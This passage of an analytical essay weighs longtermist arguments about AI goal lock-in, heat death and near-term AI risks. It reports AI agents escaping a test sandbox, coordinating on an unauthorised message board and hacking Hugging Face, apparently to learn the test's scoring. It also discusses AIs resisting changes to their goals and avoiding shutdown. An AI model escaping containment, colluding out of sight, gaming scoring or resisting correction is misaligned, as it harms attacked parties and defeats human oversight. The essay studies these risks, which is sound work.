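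Copying an AI's goals to several archives can make them last much longer. Suppose each archive has a 10% chance of burning down in any century, independently of the others, and lost archives are rebuilt from the surviving ones. The chance of losing all n archives in one century is then 0.1ⁿ. With eleven archives, the chance is one in 100 billion, which gives the goals about a 90% chance of lasting a trillion years.

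The argument that an AI could preserve its goals by storing them in many archives assumes that the archives fail independently. If each century also carries a one-in-a-million chance of an event that destroys every archive, such as vacuum decay or a flaw in software they all use, the goals will last less than 100 million years on average, however many archives there are. Even perfect copying preserves only the wording of the goals. An AI told to protect "persons" could change its mind about who counts as a person even if the file never changed.

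Settling space would spread the copies out. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that two or three generations of probes could reach almost every star, which leaves few chances for the goals to change along the way. But colonies that wait years or millennia for a reply from home would find it hard to stop one another from changing.

William MacAskill makes a broader case for lasting effects in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) He is replying to the objection that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over time, which people often combine with the view that extinction is the one exception. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists six developments that could make other effects last:

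- institutions that AGI enforces
- a global concentration of power
- widespread settlement of space
- the first immortal beings
- widespread design of new kinds of beings
- the ability of beings to modify themselves in lasting ways

Settling other star systems could change the far future if they are much easier to defend than to conquer, because whoever got to one first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks mechanisms like this are fairly likely to appear within our lifetimes, partly because he sees more than a one in three chance that AI will begin to improve itself explosively within ten years. He says he isn't very confident about any of this.

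A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep competing, so the future would be no more fixed than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection to several items on the list, but it doesn't apply to a single AI with no rival, the case Turchin considers. For lock-in to be a serious worry, one such AI would have to win completely and then keep its values, and nobody can be certain of either or rule either out.

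### How long an effect would last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether our ability to influence the future shrinks faster than the value at stake grows. He thinks the main obstacle is ignorance rather than lack of power. In his example, someone who knew the probability of every consequence of every possible action could write a book of instructions for civilisation, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade world leaders to follow it.

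In his model, an action changes the state of the world, and the change lasts until some event, good or bad, cancels it. For example, if someone prevents human extinction, a later extinction cancels the effect. The effect also ends from the time when another intelligent species would have evolved to take our place, because there would then have been a civilisation either way.

If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that the effect is still there after t years is

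e^(−rt).

The effect lasts 1/r years on average. At one chance in a thousand a year, that is a thousand years, and the chance of its lasting 10,000 years is only about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting 10¹² years, the rate can be no higher than

ln 2 / 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³ per year.

For an even chance of lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years, it can be no higher than about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰¹.

Turchin's proposal is especially vulnerable to later good events that would cancel its effect. Suppose designers leave the end of the universe out of an AI's goals. If people can still revise those goals, someone could add the missing instruction at any time in the next few billion years. Even a 5% chance of this each year would make it more than 99% likely within a century. Including the instruction from the start would then have made a difference only for the years before someone would have added it anyway.

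Tarsney used the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, while work on preventing extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He deliberately set this second figure very low. He assumed that the chance would rise by one percentage point if everyone on Earth worked only on preventing extinction for a thousand years, and that $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour.

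If people never leave the solar system and go on living six billion years of healthy life every year, the expected benefit of preventing extinction is roughly

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / r = 0.00012/r years of healthy life.

That comes to more than 10,000 only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year. If people instead spread out in all directions at a constant speed, the number of stars they have reached grows roughly as the cube of time, and

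∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴.

Making r ten times smaller can therefore make the benefit 10,000 times larger. If settlers travel at a tenth of light speed and an average of 300 million people live around each star, preventing extinction is the better use of the money when r is below about 0.000135 per year. The table shows how much good preventing extinction does, as a multiple of the good done by the public health grant. Tarsney counts only benefits that come at least a thousand years from now.

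| Rate of cancelling events per year | If people stay near Earth | If people settle the stars | Years until 99% of the benefit has arrived, with settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million | 5.6 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion | 1 billion |

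At a rate of 1 in 100,000, almost nothing after the first million years affects the result. Tarsney concludes that people should perhaps be longtermists about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. His model runs until the last stars burn out, in 10¹⁴ years, but he notes that stopping it after 10⁸ years would almost never change which grant is better. So even on a calculation that favours the far future, the end of the universe has practically no bearing on how to spend the money.

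This conclusion isn't secure, because nobody knows r. Someone who thinks it could well be below 10⁻¹⁰ per year has a reason to care about what happens in billions of years. Even a small chance that r is low has a large effect on the average. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million per year, preventing extinction does at least 47 times as much good as the public health grant. Tarsney worries that such reasoning may be fanatical. One reviewer might have given some of his more optimistic assumptions a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney thought overconfident.

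He expects the effects of changing values and institutions to fade sooner than the effects of preventing extinction, because later people can undo such changes or would have made them anyway. MacAskill's list gives a reason to doubt this, since an institution enforced by AGI could make a choice of values as hard to reverse as extinction.

### Not knowing whether an act helps or harms

An effect that lasts a million years is a reason to act only if it is likely to be good. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the worry that we can't tell whether our actions do more good or harm in the long run.

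Greaves separated an easy kind of cluelessness from a hard kind in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping a stranger across the road is an example of the easy kind. It slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys, and so eventually who meets whom and which children they have. The consequences could be enormous, but you have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so you can ignore them. The hard kind arises when there are real reasons to expect good consequences and real reasons to expect bad ones, with no obvious way to weigh them. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which could save the Earth from an impact but could also let a country aim an asteroid at its enemies.

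Lock-in raises the same problem. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that immortality would shape the future but finds it unclear whether the effect would be good. Immortal rulers might never give up power, for example, but immortals might also learn from their mistakes and become much wiser than anyone alive today. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that he is proposing only potential actions, which nobody has vetted deeply.

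Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) examines decisions by people who can't settle on a single probability. Suppose someone can say only that an asteroid deflection system has between a 40% and a 60% chance of doing good, and that it would otherwise do equal harm. Building it is the better option at 60% but not at 40%. The rule Mogensen discusses requires them to choose one option over another only if it is better on every probability in their range, so they may do either. The rule permits nearly any action if nearly all actions have long-run effects that are both huge and this uncertain.

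One reply is that she should pick a number anyway, as Tarsney's model requires. Then even a 51% chance of doing good is a reason to act. This ends the paralysis, but it makes her choice between acts with enormous consequences depend on a guess that could easily have been 49%.

Another reply is to look for acts whose long-run effects are easier to judge. Preventing extinction is the usual candidate, because survivors can still correct most of their mistakes. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness may not want to prolong it, but the case for preventing extinction is still much stronger than the case for starting another universe, which nobody could inspect or correct afterwards.

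*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* suggests using Karnofsky's "cluster thinking", which means judging a choice from several perspectives and not letting one huge, uncertain number outweigh the rest. It compares this to investing, where a person with strong opinions about the market will usually do better by buying a bit of everything than by betting on those opinions. It also favours work with clear feedback, and argues that helping in the near or medium term is often the best way to improve the far future.

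Research on whether AI systems accept correction does well by this standard. It could protect people alive today, and researchers can find out within months whether a method works on current models. Giving an AI the goal of outlasting the universe does badly, because nobody would learn for at least a trillion years whether it had been a good idea.

### Fixing the goal or keeping it open

Turchin could be right that somebody will soon set an AI's goals permanently, but that doesn't mean surviving the end of the universe should be one of them. People don't yet know how the universe will end or whether making another would be good, so they have little basis for a permanent decision. They could instead try to keep the AI correctable, so that they can change its goals as they learn more.

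Which is better depends on how likely it is that people will lose control. Let q be the chance that trying to outlast the universe is a good idea, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if an AI tries when it shouldn't. Writing the goal in now has an expected value of

qG − (1 − q)L.

Now suppose that people keep the goals open and will make the right choice once they know enough, but that there is a chance c that they lose the ability to change the goals before then. If they do, the AI never tries to escape and there is no gain or loss. Keeping the goals open is then worth (1 − c)qG, and it is the better policy when

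cqG < (1 − q)L.

If q is 10%, this is true for any value of c when G equals L, but only for c below 9% when G is a hundred times L.

So keeping the goals open isn't always better, and someone who believes that G is enormous could use this model to defend Turchin. But nobody can estimate G, whereas engineers may be able to reduce c, though much work remains. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a capable AI will tend to resist changes to its goals, and nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence that reliably wouldn't. A dictator could also take control of a correctable AI and change its goals to suit himself. Both problems are already central to work on AI risk, and solving them would be worthwhile even if no AI can outlive the universe.

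Writing survival into an AI's goals could make those problems worse by giving it another reason to avoid being switched off. It may also be unnecessary, since a correctable AI could start the search whenever people asked it to.

The same approach would work for probes. Since two or three generations of probes are enough to reach almost every star, designers could forbid a fourth and lose very little territory. They could also require each probe to accept new orders from home, and to leave most of the matter it finds untouched until then. The people who eventually sent those orders would have had much longer to find out what dark energy does.

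## The far future against near-term risks: attention, money and research agendas

Safety researchers have limited time and grant-makers have limited money, and whatever they spend on the heat death of the universe can't go toward finding out whether today's systems accept correction. Even if the far-future scenarios are possible, that is a reason not to work on them if the field has better uses for its time and money. Some critics go further and argue that talk about remote futures harms people now by drawing attention away from the damage AI already does.

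### What AI safety works on now

More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and the risks that arise as the most capable of them improve. Some of these risks have already caused documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe.

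The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. The heat death of the universe doesn't create this dilemma unless someone is about to fix an AI's goals permanently.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed large-scale unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism, and humanity losing control of AI among the worst possible outcomes. Turchin's question is closest to the loss of control, since an uncontrolled AI might pursue any goal, including outlasting the universe.

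Even research on extinction mostly concerns things that people can study today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might kill everyone. The first is accident or misuse, such as AI helping a small group make a biological weapon. The paper cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-design AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The second is an AI whose goals conflict with human interests and that resists correction.

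Researchers have also tried to agree on what to study next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines proposals from the international report with the research agendas of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute and others, and aims to set out points of broad agreement. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) included people from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, the EU AI Office and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

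Documents like these are a better guide to where the effort goes than to what matters, because broad agreement is hard to reach on a subject that few people study yet. Superintelligence was once such a subject. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now opposes the movement, recalled how hard it was to persuade leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to take it seriously. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, speaking with Torres, said that many people in the field had laughed at such warnings ten years earlier. She attributed the warnings' later influence largely to money from wealthy backers.

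The end of the universe could be a neglected subject that deserves more attention. But worries about superintelligence gained ground partly because researchers now have capable AI systems to test, whereas nobody will ever be able to run tests in an old, cold universe while there is still time to use the results.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

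In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed OpenAI's security. The company had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

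That is a large "if". According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. An off switch was of little use during the attack because the company didn't know it needed one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues, who quote him, note that he has since come to see AI as an existential risk.

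Still, people could learn from this failure. Investigators had records of what the agents did and could count how many took part. Engineers can close the route to the internet, keep the safeguards on, watch the agents more closely and rerun the test to see whether the changes work.

### Who calls it a distraction, and from what

Critics of "sci-fi" fears often treat the end of the universe and the end of humanity as one subject. They may be right that only one of these distracts from near-term risks, so it matters which one they mean.

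Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they think drive the race to build AGI: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises their argument. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics, and say that members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups.

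At the Truthdig event, Torres described cosmism as a plan to settle space and then alter the universe at the most fundamental level through "space-time engineering", another term for universe engineering. Torres also explained how large numbers of possible future people can make present suffering seem negligible. About 1.3 billion people live in severe poverty, but one estimate of the number of possible future people is 10⁵⁸. If everyone counts equally, the poor make up about one part in 10⁴⁹ of the total.

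Gebru gave the example of workers in Kenya who filtered disturbing text from ChatGPT. One of them said that after five months, he had lost his family because of the work's effect on his mental state. Gebru argued that people who expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction can treat such harm as minor and acceptable by comparison. A summary of the paper by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, recommends building systems with a well-defined purpose, because nobody can design proper safety tests for a machine meant to do everything.

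The complaint about accountability is stronger than the one about eugenics. A company that mistreats workers should answer for it regardless of what it believes about the future. But whether an AI could escape human control, or whether dark energy is constant, doesn't depend on who first took an interest in the question or why.

The philosopher Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, also rejects both the hope that humanity's descendants will live for trillions of years and the priority that longtermists give to preventing extinction. Her main example is climate change. If a disaster would kill billions of people but leave enough survivors to rebuild, a longtermist may rank it below a less likely disaster that would kill everyone. She thinks this makes longtermists callous towards people who are already dying. She thinks a more fundamental problem than misplaced attention is that someone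 who only adds up well-being can't see the history of injustice that leaves some groups much more exposed to harm than others.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, comes closest to attacking Turchin's question directly. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he said that heat death looks like an urgent problem only to someone who sees the universe as a store of resources to turn into as much value as possible. He also pointed out that growth has to end long before then. At 3% growth a year, he said, people would use all the energy on Earth within a couple of hundred years, all the Sun's output about a thousand years later, and all the energy in the observable universe a few thousand years after that.

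The middle figure is easy to check. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts today, and the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶. At 3% a year, the time it takes to get from one to the other is

ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) / ln 1.03 ≈ 1,030 years.

This is a very good argument against endless growth, but a weaker one against endless survival, because a civilisation that followed Dyson's plan would use less power over time.

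Becker is just as critical of the fear of extinction. He writes on his website that the fear of a rogue AI exterminating humanity comes at the expense of work on crucial problems such as climate change. He told Hendrix that global warming is mainly a problem of political persuasion, so a superintelligence could solve it only by taking over the world. This argument does not apply to heat death, which persuasion cannot prevent.

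Ball criticises warnings that AI could cause extinction within years. He was writing after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then gave the estimate of more than 10% mentioned earlier, though Ball says it covers the next decade rather than the period to 2030. Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number. He would rather people worried about fraud, child sexual abuse images, breach of copyright and deepfakes that undermine elections, and he fears that talk of extinction gives companies a smokescreen. He also thinks that saying an AI has "gone rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the machine.

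In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Ball says the real argument is about framing rather than probabilities, because the industry has been allowed to decide what the public debate is about. But without some view about the probabilities, nobody could tell a distraction from a real danger. His question about where a number came from is the better objection, and it would be even harder to answer for someone who estimated the probability of escaping the universe.

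Carissa Véliz, who doubts extinction forecasts, told The Irish Times that paying so much attention to them, and panicking over them, makes the world more dangerous, and that fear can paralyse people. She also compared technology executives to the bankers of 2008, because the people making the decisions don't carry most of the risk. Her main concern is that fear will make AI's real dangers worse, rather than that talk of extinction distracts from them. She is discussing extinction in the coming years, so her argument probably applies less to the heat death of the universe, which few people are likely to panic about.

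### What the defenders answer

Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into steps so that they could check each one. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, give technology executives more influence, focus companies on future risks, and lead to laws aimed at future systems. These effects are then supposed to draw attention away from present harm.

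They found little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply and probably caused much of the worry as well. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually gained influence by playing risks down. The governor of California vetoed a bill in 2024 that focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models, but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. An executive order from President Biden covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

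This reply has limits, since attention to present harms may have grown while warnings about extinction were in the news but might have grown faster without them. One of the paper's seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data might help people now but do nothing to prevent extinction.

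*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one kind of harm can increase concern about another. This is plausible for extinction because some of the remedies overlap with those for near-term harms. Rules that make a company test its models and report failures, for example, could help prevent both fraud and catastrophe. But hardly any remedy for deepfakes would help anyone survive the heat death of the universe, so the same argument doesn't support work on that problem.

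Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is a more general defence of the people whom Gebru and Torres criticise. Brennan says Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases to test moral principles, and hardly anyone acts on them. People who worry about AI generally expect it to become dangerous well before 2100. Brennan says no significant number of them have reshaped their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance because so many digital minds might be at stake.

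At the Truthdig event, Gebru described someone who did reason that way. More than ten years earlier, this person had told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else because so many people would live in the future. But one conversation can't show how common this reasoning is, and Brennan is probably right about most people who work on AI safety.

Brennan also thinks the disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years. A longtermist might even care more about the climate than other people do. Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction from climate change at one in a thousand, and Brennan suggests that anyone who gave full weight to future generations would have to seriously consider temporarily banning aeroplanes on that basis.

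This defence separates the worry about AI from cosmic speculation, so it does not support the speculation. Brennan says effective altruists commonly want to "get off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to an absurd conclusion. Human reasoning is fallible, and someone who concludes that a terrible act is justified has probably made a mistake. Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled place to stop. Turchin's suggestion that preventing the end of the universe could be a priority for effective altruism is an extreme conclusion of this kind.

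A better defence of a little cosmic thinking comes from Swoboda and colleagues' reply to another objection. Some critics say that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or short-sighted, so reducing those failings would be enough and nobody needs to study extreme scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Turchin's scenario does draw attention to one failing, fixing an AI's goals too early, but people can learn that lesson in an afternoon at most.

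### Testing the charge on newspaper readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether fear of existential risk from AI makes people worry less about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

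Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. The first group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

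Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how far reading about existential risk changed the average answers:

| Belief | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
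| Immediate harms are likely | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Only the −0.42 figure supports the distraction charge. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. After they adjusted for this, a change at least that large would occur by chance about 5.1% of the time if the headlines had no effect, just over the usual 5% limit. Study 3 was larger and found no such drop. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so both results could be right if British readers react differently. The safest conclusion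 is that any distraction effect on readers is small.

These experiments don't settle how scenarios about the end of the universe affect concern for near-term risks. The headlines were about AI destroying humanity, which might make readers more alert to AI's other dangers. A story about a computer escaping heat death in 10¹⁰⁰ years might leave them unmoved, or make the whole subject seem silly. The participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, and could rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which harms to address.

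*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test whether cosmic scenarios divert funding, researchers could ask grant officers to divide a fixed sum among proposals, and include one about the heat death of the universe for only half of them. If that proposal took money mainly from astronomy, this would suggest that such scenarios draw little funding away from work on current AI harms.

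### Dividing a budget

Even someone who thinks near-term risks matter far more might want to spend a little on the far future. Brennan notes that large effective altruist funders spread their money over several causes, and compares this to picking apples, where it is better to take the easy ones from many trees than to climb for the last few on the fullest tree.

Economists call this diminishing returns. A simple version assumes that each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good, so the benefit grows with the logarithm of the spending. Suppose that a funder has a budget B and spends x of it on near-term risks and the rest on the end of the universe. If the two problems have weights w₁ and w₂, the total benefit is

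w₁ ln x + w₂ ln(B − x).

The last dollar spent on each problem should do the same amount of good, since otherwise the funder could do better by moving it. That happens when

w₁/x = w₂/(B − x),

so each problem's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight. If near-term risks have a weight of 1,000 and the end of the universe has a weight of 1, the end of the universe gets 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Out of $100 million, that is about $100,000, enough to pay one researcher for a year or so.

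The weights measure how much the problems matter, but the work may fail, so the funder can multiply each weight by the chance that the work achieves anything. Suppose that near-term research has a 50% chance and research on escaping the universe has a 0.05% chance, which is 1,000 times lower. The second project's share drops to about 0.0001%, or $100. That wouldn't pay for any research, so in practice the funder should give the project nothing.

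The table shows the share of the budget that goes to the end of the universe for other weights and chances:

| Weights, near-term risks to end of universe | Equal chances of success | Chance 1,000 times lower for end of universe | Chance 1 million times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 1 million | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 50% |

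Someone who gives the far future enormous weight can therefore justify spending half the budget on a project that will almost certainly fail. Diminishing returns guarantee the smaller problem some money, but they don't prevent fanaticism. The smaller problem gets money even when it should get none, because this formula makes the first dollar spent on any problem infinitely valuable.

The funder should also count what other people already spend. Suppose that near-term risks get $400 million from other sources, and that astronomers and physicists spend $1 million on questions that any escape plan would depend on, such as what dark energy does. With the new $100 million, the total is $501 million. At weights of 1,000 to 1 and equal chances, work on the end of the universe should get about $500,000. It already gets twice that, so the funder should spend the whole $100 million on near-term risks.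 The dollar figures are invented, but governments do pay for surveys such as DESI, and they would keep doing so even if nobody in AI safety were interested in heat death.

### What strange ideas cost the field

Besides money, people who work on AI safety need officials, journalists and other scientists to take them seriously, and many already don't. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and a *Washington Post* article in which critics said such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Those critics were talking about extinction, and it would be even easier to say the same of a machine that outlives the stars and creates a new universe, as Asimov's computer does.

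There is some evidence that it is hard to get people to act on remote dangers, and heat death is about as remote from anyone's life as a danger can be. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers tested messages of this kind on 1,063 people.

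However, this study measured whether messages engage the public, not whether people trust the messenger. Its authors mostly work for campaigning and communications groups, so they may value public mobilisation more than others would. Nobody seems to have measured how much credibility a safety researcher loses by discussing the end of the universe.

The budget example shows how small a loss would matter. With weights of 1,000 to 1 and equal chances, doubling the money for the end of the universe adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total benefit. Losing 1% of the near-term budget takes away

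1,000 × ln(1/0.99) ≈ 10,

which is more than 14 times as much. If the association with cosmic speculation put off enough donors to cost near-term work even 0.07% of its budget, or about $70,000, the extra research on heat death would do more harm than good.

Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. Torres and Becker have both drawn attention to what influential people in AI believe about the distant future, and their case would be much stronger if those people seemed to be hiding those beliefs. Brennan, who disagrees with Torres about almost everything else, thinks the idea of TESCREAL is useful when it makes unspoken assumptions visible to outsiders. Someone who thinks an AI should try to outlast the universe, and who can influence its goals, ought to say so, because other people have a right to object.

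Researchers can discuss these ideas openly without presenting them as evidence of AI risk. A philosopher who publishes a paper on heat death in a philosophy journal is unlikely to confuse anyone about the safety of next year's models. But if a company put the same argument in a safety report, readers could reasonably ask why it was there and whether the company had tested the model properly.
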